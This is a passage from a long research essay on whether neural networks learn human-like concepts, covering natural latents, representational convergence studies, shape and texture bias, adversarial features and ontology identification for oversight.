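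The first direction holds because X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Bob's latent, and each of them determines Alice's latent. Two independent variables can both determine a quantity only if it is constant, so Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about Alice's. For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it can't vary together with X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone, which gives redundancy.

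Small violations of the conditions lead to small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another thousand times. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. Someone who knows the coin's bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same result.

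The theorem guarantees less than the natural abstraction hypothesis claims. A system may have no natural latent. If it has one, Alice's latent could be a very complicated function of Bob's, and Bob may never compute it. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many learners to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It also doesn't depend on any single observation, which suits a learner that needs to be robust. They offer these as intuitive reasons, which the theorem doesn't cover.

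### Is "bird" a natural latent?

We can apply the conditions to a taxonomy by imagining a world with only ducks, hawks, beagles and terriers, all equally common. The two parts are an animal's head and its feet. Ducks have flat bills and webbed feet, hawks have hooked bills and talons, and either part is also enough to tell a beagle from a terrier.

"Bird" is redundant, because either the head or the feet are enough to tell whether the animal is a bird. But it doesn't mediate, because even when we know the animal is a bird, seeing its bill still tells us whether it has webbed feet or talons. The head and feet share one more bit of information than "bird" captures. The natural latent in this world is the kind of animal (duck, hawk, beagle or terrier). We can identify it from either part, and once we know it, neither part gives us more information about the other.

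The proof assumes only that the concept we want to translate is redundant. Any learner whose latent mediates between heads and feet therefore has enough information to tell whether an animal is a bird, but also whether it is "a duck or a beagle", since either part reveals that too. When every part reveals the exact kind of animal, every grouping of the kinds is redundant, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the groups in a human taxonomy.

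The human grouping does better when each part reveals less about the animal. A scrap of down and a fragment of hollow bone might each show that an animal was a bird without showing which bird, so "bird" is redundant over these parts, unlike "a duck or a beagle". A hierarchy could be natural in this sense if small fragments revealed the broad categories and the narrow ones required more of the animal. "Bird" still wouldn't mediate between the parts, because large birds have both large bones and large feathers, so a natural latent would also have to include size.

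Whether a category is a natural latent for two photographs depends on how we choose them. Two photographs of the same animal share its species, its plumage and perhaps the weather, so "bird" doesn't mediate between them. If a researcher instead picks a category at random and draws two photographs from it independently, the category mediates by construction. If we can also tell the category from either photograph alone, it is a natural latent. When people sort photographs into categories and sample from them this way, even an arbitrary category can meet both conditions, including the meaningless group of flutes, lemons and lions in the experiment by Ahn and colleagues.

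Clustering classes doesn't test mediation or redundancy. Those conditions concern the parts of a single system, whereas the tree shows which whole classes a model treats as similar. A classifier that recognised birds only by their complete outline could still group them in one branch, even though it couldn't identify a bird from its head or feet alone. In a network in full neural collapse, the distances between classes show no bird branch, but real bills and feathers are still just as informative about whether an animal is a bird.

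We could test redundancy by showing a classifier only heads or only feet and checking whether it recognises birds in both cases. To test mediation, we would measure how well heads predict feet among birds. This requires data about animals, which confusion matrices don't contain.

### Unique, useful or convergent

Even if natural concepts exist, there could be one correct set or several. The comments on Wentworth's alignment post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro* include a distinction, credited to John Maxwell, between a "unique abstraction hypothesis" and a "useful abstraction hypothesis". On the unique version, each phenomenon has only one natural summary, so a capable AI system would end up with the concepts people have, at least where the human concepts are natural. On the useful version, several summaries work well, and people and machines may choose different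 ones.

The comment rejects the unique version because cultures and academic fields develop different abstractions even though people have nearly the same brains. Some ancient cultures, for example, had no concept of zero. The comment is still optimistic about alignment, because the useful abstractions may be few enough for a system to learn most of them, including the human ones. Someone would then have to identify the human ones, which would be much less of a problem if the unique version were true.

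A reply in the same discussion defends a position between the two. It accepts that not all minds use all natural abstractions, since people on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow. But it holds that the set of natural abstractions is approximately discrete, meaning that no two of them are arbitrarily similar. So if two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, they have the same concept, though one may divide snow into more kinds than the other. Discreteness would also explain how someone can learn a new word from a few examples, since there are only a few candidates for its meaning.

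If concepts are discrete, another learner might have no group for birds, or might divide birds more finely, but it shouldn't have a group that contains every bird except penguins and also includes bats. Such near misses would count against the hypothesis if they were common among capable learners. A correlation with WordNet can't detect them because it averages over all pairs of classes, so we would need to check the boundaries of particular groups.

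*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes agreement to what learners have in common. It argues that learners may form the same abstractions when they have similar data, goals and limits, and different ones when those conditions change. The post compares this to evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to move quickly through water without wasting energy. Their shared shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas but have no spine, and they look completely different.

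The post separates two claims that the natural abstraction hypothesis combines, abstractability and convergence. Similar learners could converge even if their shared concepts depend mainly on what the learners have in common. Most of the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis therefore fits the weaker hypothesis equally well. The post accepts natural latents as one source of convergence, but points out that they don't settle which abstractions a particular learner will use, or whether those abstractions survive a change in its design or training goal. (It illustrates the danger with adversarial examples.)

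The post also distinguishes concepts by how widely they should be shared. All learners in this universe encounter objects that persist over time, and computation always takes resources. They therefore benefit from compressing what they observe, for instance by treating an apple as one object. For this reason, aliens should have concepts of arithmetic and approximate objects. They may also have concepts of containers and tools if they live at about our scale and act in similar environments. According to the post, they are more likely to share our concepts of chairs, money and promises if they study Earth or learn from human data.

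The first commenter on the post questions whether the two hypotheses differ, arguing that the pressures that matter are nearly universal: to predict well and to use little time and memory. If all learners face these pressures, and the pressures are enough to produce the same abstractions, then the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts the same convergence. Even the dolphin's shape partly reflects the world, since water resists anything that moves through it. The commenter accepts that the stronger hypothesis would fail if learners also needed to share other pressures to form the same abstractions.

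Experiments can partly answer whether learners need further pressures. The masked autoencoder that Takahashi and colleagues tested also had to predict well with limited resources, yet it agreed with people's judgements far less than the contrastive networks did. This suggests that the training goal matters, as the convergent hypothesis predicts. But this is one network, measured at its last layer, and a more capable autoencoder might find the same groups as the contrastive networks.

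### Concepts that depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural*, another post in this debate, attributes nearly all convergence to similarities between the learners. A system with a black-and-white camera won't develop the concept "blue", even if it explores the same world as one with a colour camera. Someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis probably wouldn't consider these counterexamples, and the post tries to work out what they would accept as one.

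Its main example is a game on a 6 by 6 grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of any pixel it reaches. In one version, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could list what to do at each of the 36 pixels, but one that has to be short will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

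Another version rewards white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner square of 4 by 4. A short program for this version would use "rim" and "inner square" instead. The two divisions of the grid are completely unrelated: each half contains 10 rim pixels and 8 inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in tells us nothing about whether it is on the rim. The two programs observe the same world in the same way and have the same limits on memory, but different goals lead them to different concepts. (This is a thought experiment, though the outcome seems likely.)

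According to the post, if the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to learners with similar senses, environments, limits and goals, it comes close to a "trivial abstractions hypothesis", the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

A defender replies in the comments that the hypothesis requires much less similarity than this. The environments must be mostly the same, but the senses can differ. Learners with very different senses may need to be more capable before they converge. People can't see ultraviolet light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. Goals and constraints can also differ, as long as they reward fairly general abilities and the system acquires those abilities. If such systems still failed to converge, the defender says, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

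The pixel game doesn't meet this standard, because playing it requires no general ability. Its grid also starts in a random configuration, so if each pixel's colour is independent, the pixels share no information for a natural latent to summarise. The game shows that goals determine concepts where the world has no structure, but not that they would override a structure as strong as the one found among animals, where feathers, bills and hollow bones occur together.

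But the defender's reply also weakens the evidence from image classifiers, because an ImageNet classifier is a narrow system too. On the defender's account, a narrow system typically uses only some of the natural abstractions, and is more likely to use the same ones as a system with similar senses and pressures. So agreement between two classifiers, like disagreement between two pixel games, is a poor guide to what a general system would do.

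People provide better examples, because they have general abilities. Another comment under Wentworth's post describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who follow their progress between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, although it may not exist. The navigators found it very hard to understand maps drawn from above. Both groups were capable and knew the same ocean, but they used different concepts for the same task. This counts against a unique set of concepts but fits a limited set of useful ones, since people in both groups could learn the other system with effort.

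### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest empirical case for convergence. It proposes that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Quanta Magazine quotes the senior author, Phillip Isola, as saying that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

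Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. The models that solved more tasks in a standard set of tests tended to have representations that were more similar to one another than those of weaker models. To compare vision models with language models, they then gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. The share of common neighbours tended to be higher for more capable models.

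They suggest three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions, which limits the options further.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which this convergence would be exact. Suppose that a model learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. In the ideal case, the similarity that it assigns to them is, apart from a constant,

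log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. Two observations that occur together four times as often as chance would predict get a value of log 4 ≈ 1.4. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the sentences, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities.

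Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one, since thousands of photographs could have the caption "a bird on a branch". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across models, but considers the Platonic interpretation unmotivated and draws attention to the assumption of one-to-one correspondence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs contain the same information. They found that more detailed captions improved the alignment.

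They also list reasons for caution that bear on the fourth premise. Researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so convergence may partly reflect what they choose to build. Systems built for a single purpose might not converge at all. The alignment between vision and language models also reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that the two models' lists of ten neighbours for each item had 1.6 items in common on average. This is far from complete agreement, though well above the 0.1 or so (ten times 10/1,023) that two unrelated models would share among the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions.

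### What survived the correction for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of values in a representation. A common measure called CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities in two models. It gives unrelated models a score above zero, and this score grows with the ratio of width to the number of items compared. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

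To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that the pictures no longer go with their captions, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times gives a threshold *c* that only 5% of chance scores exceed. The corrected score is

max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c)),

where *s* is the original score. With invented numbers, a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 would give a corrected score of 0.14. So would a score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02. Two measures can therefore look very different before the correction and show the same agreement afterwards.

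Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the share of common neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The chance level for this measure depends on the number of neighbours and the number of items, but not on width.

The models thus still agreed about which items are close to each other, but not about how close. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. According to EPFL, models learn that cars belong near other cars and animals near other animals, while the larger arrangement can differ considerably between models.

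The upper branches of a class hierarchy depend on how distant groups are arranged, so it matters whether the agreement is limited to close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends further. It points out that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure looks at close items and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all items and depends on numerical similarities.

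You and colleagues therefore used a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. They connect the two closest items, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link between items that are already connected, until all the items form one network. This network is called a minimum spanning tree. It contains the same links that a clustering procedure would use if it always merged the two groups with the closest pair of members, so two models that share many links also share much of the structure of their class trees.

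For all 204 pairs of models, the overlap between the two spanning trees was significantly above chance after the correction, and it generally grew with model size. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores fell quickly. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where *d₁* and *d₂* are its lengths in the two models after scaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. With τ = 0.1, a link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of 0.39. At this setting, the spanning trees kept 35% of their original score and the neighbour lists 39%. With τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%, and the growth with model size became weaker as the test became stricter.

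However, a spanning tree depends heavily on local structure. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and one such link can serve at most two items. For 1,024 items, at least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore connect nearest neighbours. This may be why the two measures correlated at 0.968 across the model pairs. Few links join large groups, such as animals and vehicles, so two models could disagree about all of those links and still have a high overlap. You and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures only one kind of global structure.

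These results somewhat support the fourth premise, because they cover very different kinds of models and the agreement grows with capability. But the language models learned from human writing, the vision models learned mostly from photographs people took, and the test items came from Wikipedia. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain the alignment, since a representation depends on the items as well as the model.

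*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to shared architecture and shared data. It found that untrained models had a higher average CKA than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612). But Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflates CKA, so the untrained models' high score may come partly from the measure and is weak evidence that training makes models less alike.

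*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a further, philosophical objection. Models may converge on a shared statistical model of their observations without recovering the structure of reality, and some of the correlations they share may be spurious. For example, if photographs of cows usually include grass, all vision models may learn to associate the two. Their agreement would then reflect where people photograph cows rather than what a cow is.

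### How much a result should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our confidence in each explanation. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose we start with a probability of 1/3 for each of three explanations: the groups are in the world, they come from pressures the learners share, or people supplied them. In reality, the causes could be mixed. We estimate how likely the result would be under each explanation and multiply that likelihood by the explanation's starting probability. We then divide each product by the sum of the three products, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

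The first result is that a classifier trained on ImageNet labels produces a human-like tree. All three explanations predict this, so we might choose likelihoods of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, which hardly change the probabilities of the explanations.

For the second result, suppose that a network with a new design learns from a camera that drifts through ordinary scenes, with no labels, no captions and no photographer, and that it forms the same groups. This would be quite likely if the groups are in the world, less likely if they depend on pressures that the new network may not share, and surprising if people supplied them. With likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, we get:

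| | In the world | Shared pressures | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After the ImageNet tree | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| After the drifting camera | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

The second result is much stronger evidence because its likelihoods differ. If the network had failed to form the groups, the likelihoods would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the final probabilities would be 0.13, 0.32 and 0.55.

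Repeating the first experiment with more networks does little to distinguish the explanations. Ten such results would multiply the odds of "in the world" over "supplied by people" by only about 1.7 (0.95/0.9 to the tenth power), even if they were independent, which they aren't when the networks share their photographs. They would not change the odds of "in the world" over "shared pressures", because those two explanations predict the tree equally well.

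Even the drifting camera favours "in the world" over "shared pressures" by only 1.6 to 1. To separate these two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep the environment the same and vary the learners as much as possible, for instance by giving one sonar instead of a camera, or a goal unrelated to recognising objects. All the learners would also need to be capable enough that a failure to converge couldn't be explained by a lack of ability.

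## How classifiers can agree on groups and differ on concepts

The fifth premise is that agreement on groups carries over to the concepts a human overseer needs. The step from groups to concepts can fail even if the other four premises are true, because two systems can group the same things for different reasons. A network could sort animals into the same branches as people do and still have a different concept of "bird".

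### Coverage and criterion

A concept has a coverage, which is the set of things it applies to, and a criterion, which is the feature or rule that decides whether something belongs. A classifier and a person can agree about "bird" in three ways:

- They pick out the same photographs in the test set.
- They would also pick out the same photographs elsewhere, including ones unlike any in the test set.
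- They use the same criterion.

Two classifiers that apply the same criterion without mistakes will sort things into the same groups, but classifiers can also form the same groups using different criteria. For example, "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" are different criteria that cover exactly the same triangles. Criteria for animals rarely match so perfectly. "Has feathers" and "can fly" cover nearly the same animals in most collections of photographs, but they differ on penguins and bats.

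A confusion matrix contains information only about the first kind of agreement, and that information is incomplete because the matrix counts answers without recording which photographs received them. A tree contains even less information. Specifying one tree of a thousand classes, with two branches at every fork, takes about 9,500 bits, while a single uncompressed CIFAR photograph (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) takes 24,576. The tree can therefore hold very little of what a network has learned about how birds look.

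### Trout, sharks, sparrows and eagles

Suppose two classifiers have the same four classes: trout, shark, sparrow and eagle. Both use the animal's apparent size to tell a trout from a shark and a sparrow from an eagle, and they make the same mistakes when they do. The first classifier tells fish from birds by whether the body has fins or wings, while the second uses whether the animal is surrounded by water or sky.

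The test set has 100 photographs of each class. All the fish are in water and all the birds are in the sky. With invented numbers, both classifiers produce this table, with the true class at the left:

| | trout | shark | sparrow | eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trout | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| shark | 8 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| sparrow | 0 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| eagle | 0 | 0 | 9 | 91 |

The two classifiers agree on all 400 photographs, so their trees are the same. Sparrow and eagle join first with 21 errors, then trout and shark with 18, and the two groups join last. A person would name the groups "bird" and "fish", as WordNet does.

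Suppose both classifiers are given a photograph of an eagle swooping over a lake, with only water behind it. The first detects wings and a large animal, and answers "eagle". The second detects water and a large animal, and answers "shark". We would expect the first to be right on about 91 of 100 such photographs and the second on none. With a photograph of a shark leaping clear of the sea, the first would answer "shark" and the second "eagle".

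Adding more pictures of the same kind to the test set would be a slow way to reveal the difference. If one eagle photograph in a thousand has water behind the bird, a test with 100 eagle photographs has about a 10% chance of including such a picture. To find out which criterion a classifier uses, we need pictures for which the possible criteria give different answers.

### Cats with elephant skin

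Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such pictures for shape and texture. They used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to produce, for example, a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), including AlexNet and ResNet-50.

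All four networks correctly classified the original pictures of objects and textures, and people also recognised almost all of them. People and networks agreed much less on the mixed pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

One reason may be that ImageNet doesn't require a network to learn overall shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version of ResNet-50 that can only use patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, so it can't relate an animal's head to its tail. The correct class was still among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

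The researchers then gave every ImageNet photograph the texture of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the resulting images. Of this network's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape. On ordinary photographs, which it had never trained on, its top five answers included the correct class 82.6% of the time. The same design can therefore learn to classify by shape or by texture, depending on the training images.

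### Newer tests of shape and texture

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since questioned these results in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, arguing that many of the mixed pictures are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some pictures and the texture in others, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The low agreement on textures also weakens the human result, since people may have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't recognise the texture.

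The scoring method also affects how strongly classifiers appear to favor texture over shape. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape for 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture for 21%, on average. The usual method limits the choice to a short list of classes, which raises these figures to 20% and 30%. Texture's share of the answers that named either one therefore falls from 84% to 60%.

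Kim and colleagues made a new test that presents shape and texture separately, each in a pure form. It uses classes that people and networks can recognise from one cue, such as clocks from their shape and strawberries from their texture. A network scores 1 if the correct class is its first choice, 1/2 if it is its second, and so on. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. But the new figure depends on which classes the researchers chose for each cue. A network could also recognise each cue on its own and still follow the texture when the two conflict.

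Another method is to remove one kind of information from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this method in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and found that the networks had no inherent texture bias. They relied strongly on local shape, though less so with modern training methods. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that one alteration may lower accuracy more than another simply because it does more damage to the image.

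They therefore estimated the damage separately from the networks' answers. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is

1 − J(altered) / J(original).

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them to disrupt shape. At equal measured damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture. But if the measurements overstate the damage from warping, the blur was more severe than the warp it was compared with, which weakens this conclusion.

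The two teams may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Blurring removes fine edges as well as texture. At one setting, it reduced two measures of texture to 39% and 30% of their normal values, but it also reduced one of two measures of shape to 57%. The outline of an ear a few pixels wide counts as local shape, yet blurring meant to remove texture would erase it too. Both results are compatible with networks that rely heavily on small details, whether we call those details texture or local shape.

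Newer designs seem to depend less on these details. Jiang and colleagues tested models on blurred and warped images. At one setting for each alteration, the convolutional networks kept 68% of their accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping, while five vision transformers kept about 84% after either. Kim and colleagues found a statistically significant preference for shape in all six large models they tested, three from the OpenCLIP family and three from DINOv2.

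These findings support defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis, who often reply that texture bias is limited to weak models trained on still photographs and that larger models or richer data will remove it. People see objects move and view them from several sides, which makes shape easier to learn. The newer results and the experiment on painted textures show that texture bias isn't a permanent feature of neural networks, but the newer models may still use different criteria from people. A preference for shape can be statistically significant and still far weaker than people's. Shape also includes many possible criteria, so one model might recognise birds by their wings and another by their beaks.

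### Reliance on backgrounds

None of these tests isolates the background, the misleading cue in the eagle example. Geirhos and colleagues used objects on white backgrounds, Kim and colleagues designed their shape cues to avoid background clutter, and Jiang and colleagues altered the background along with the object.

Among older networks, GoogLeNet's useful features for fishes included the background, and AlexNet may have used snow to recognise bears.

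A class hierarchy would be a poor way to detect whether a network relies on backgrounds. When Huang and colleagues painted out most of the background in AlexNet's training photographs, its class similarities stayed largely the same, so the hierarchy looks much the same whether or not a network had the chance to learn from backgrounds.

A direct test would show a classifier the same eagle against sky and then against water, and count how often its answer changes. The older results show that classifiers can rely on backgrounds, but they provide little evidence of how common this is in 2026 models.

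### Features that people cannot see

Shape, texture and backgrounds are all visible to people, even when people don't use them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks also use patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

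E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it still agrees when an opponent makes the worst possible small change *δ* to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose one feature has an average agreement of 0.8, and the opponent can lower it by 0.1, to 0.7. The feature remains useful. Another has an average agreement of 0.3, but the opponent can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so it is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features.

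To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture very slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class. They then labelled the picture with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

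In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat and every cat a ship. A network that learned the visible features under the fixed rule would get almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The results were:

| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
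| Changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the random version, some visible information about the new class may have leaked into the pictures, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a study that found a small effect of this kind. Leakage can't easily explain the result for the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong class. The new networks must have learned a pattern in the small changes that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

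This is strong evidence against the step from groups to concepts, because a network can classify ordinary pictures correctly with features that no person would recognise as "cat". It also complicates the fourth premise, because networks can converge with each other on features that people don't share. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks with different designs learned these features, and that the designs that learned them best were also the easiest to fool with pictures made to fool the original network.

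*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical paper from 2020, accepts that these features are useful for prediction and not just accidents of one training set. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did better than chance for most of the images. But people can guess a machine's answer without using the machine's criterion to classify the image themselves.

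The 2019 experiment is limited because its test photographs came from the same collections as its training photographs. A feature could help classify both sets because of how people gathered or processed the pictures, but fail on pictures from elsewhere.

### Classifiers that use several resolutions

The usual defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training set. In August 2024, the best accuracy on altered pictures on a public leaderboard was 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.67% for CIFAR-100, according to *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Each colour value could change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

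Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that people are harder to fool because the eye moves constantly and receives a scene at several levels of sharpness. So they made copies of each 32 by 32 pixel picture at 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarged the copies again, added noise and small shifts, and trained a network on all four versions at once. They also combined predictions from many layers, so that the answer didn't depend on any single layer. An alteration that makes the last layer's prediction wrong often leaves the middle layers' predictions largely unchanged.

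When researchers altered pictures to fool these classifiers, the changes often made sense to people. Adding a dark outline turned a cloud into a mountain, with the white of the cloud as snow. Adding an edge down the middle turned a pear into two apples. If a picture has to look something like a mountain before a classifier will label it "mountain", the classifier's criterion is probably close to ours.

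However, these demonstrations allowed changes of up to 128 steps, half of the full range, and changes that large are easy to see. With the standard limit of 8 steps, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best combination of models, without adversarial training, reached accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found much lower accuracy under attack. The classifier adds random noise and combines its layers in an unusual way, which makes it hard for an attack program to work out which changes to a picture will help. They attacked a simpler version that averaged the layers, then used the altered pictures against the original classifier. They also averaged over many rounds of noise. On samples of 100 pictures, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10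 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Some of the successful changes looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not.

These figures are corrected. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the changes in the first version of the re-test accumulated over up to 20 rounds and could reach 160 steps. He reported preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model. He also showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within the 8-step limit, with a short list of possible answers. Most of the audience made the same mistakes as the model, taking a house for a road and a sea for a mountain.

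If that happened often, the accuracy figures would understate how well the classifier agrees with people, because every changed answer counts as a failure. But Fort's evidence is two pictures and a short list of answers. To settle the question, someone would need to show people a large random sample of successful alterations and count how often their answers also change.

The multi-resolution work shows that changing a network's design can make at least some of its weaknesses more human-like. It doesn't show that the network has acquired human criteria, since small changes to most pictures still fool it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that meaningful-looking changes are not a reliable sign of robustness. These findings weaken the case made in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. The paper uses the 2024 result as its main example of a design that produces human-like abstractions, but doesn't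 mention the re-test.

Scale alone had not solved the problem by 2024 either. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's altered pictures also misled commercial models, including GPT-4, which were far larger than these classifiers and trained on much richer data. The newer models that have since replaced them may be harder to fool.

### When someone searches for disagreement

Fort and Lakshminarayanan distinguish agreement in most cases, which ordinary tests measure, from agreement in all cases, which requires testing by an active search for exceptions. A very simple classifier shows how different these can be. Suppose it calculates its score for "cat" by adding half of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR photograph and subtracting the other half, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. We change every value by 8/255.

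If we choose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.7. Choosing every direction to raise the score moves it by 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96, about 55 times as far. The classifier could therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to fool with changes chosen this way.

Rare photographs cause a similar problem. Suppose a classifier and a person disagree about one ordinary photograph in 10,000. A test with 1,000 photographs has a 90% chance of finding no disagreement, but a search through a million would find about 100. A program that adjusts a picture step by step to raise the classifier's score can also produce pictures that no camera would take, and the test gives no information about whether the classifier and the person would agree on those.

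Anyone who searches for the picture with the highest score, even without hostile intent, will tend to find places where the classifier's criterion differs from the human one. In the example with four animals, a search for the picture that the second classifier rates most shark-like might return a large ship at sea.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey picture and adjusted it to raise the "apple" score of each of three CIFAR-100 networks separately. When they used a standard network or an adversarially trained one, only that network classified the resulting picture as an apple. The picture from the multi-resolution network looked like an apple to people, and the other two networks also classified it as one.

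## What ontology identification and human oversight would need

The fifth premise is about the concepts a human overseer needs. Oversight takes more than a system that sorts pictures as people do. Suppose a system runs a warehouse and calculates that its next plan would leave a worker trapped behind a shelf. The overseer then faces a case of ontology identification, which is to find whatever represents the worker in those calculations and learn what the system predicts about the worker, even if no camera shows the spot.

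### Goals, diamonds and questions

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a system whose goal refers to states in its own model of the world. If the system replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer refer to anything. He proposed looking for a probabilistic mapping between the two models under which they behave as similarly as possible. The system can then value each new state according to the old states it maps to. This method doesn't require anyone to know what the states mean, but the mapping could swap two things that behave alike.

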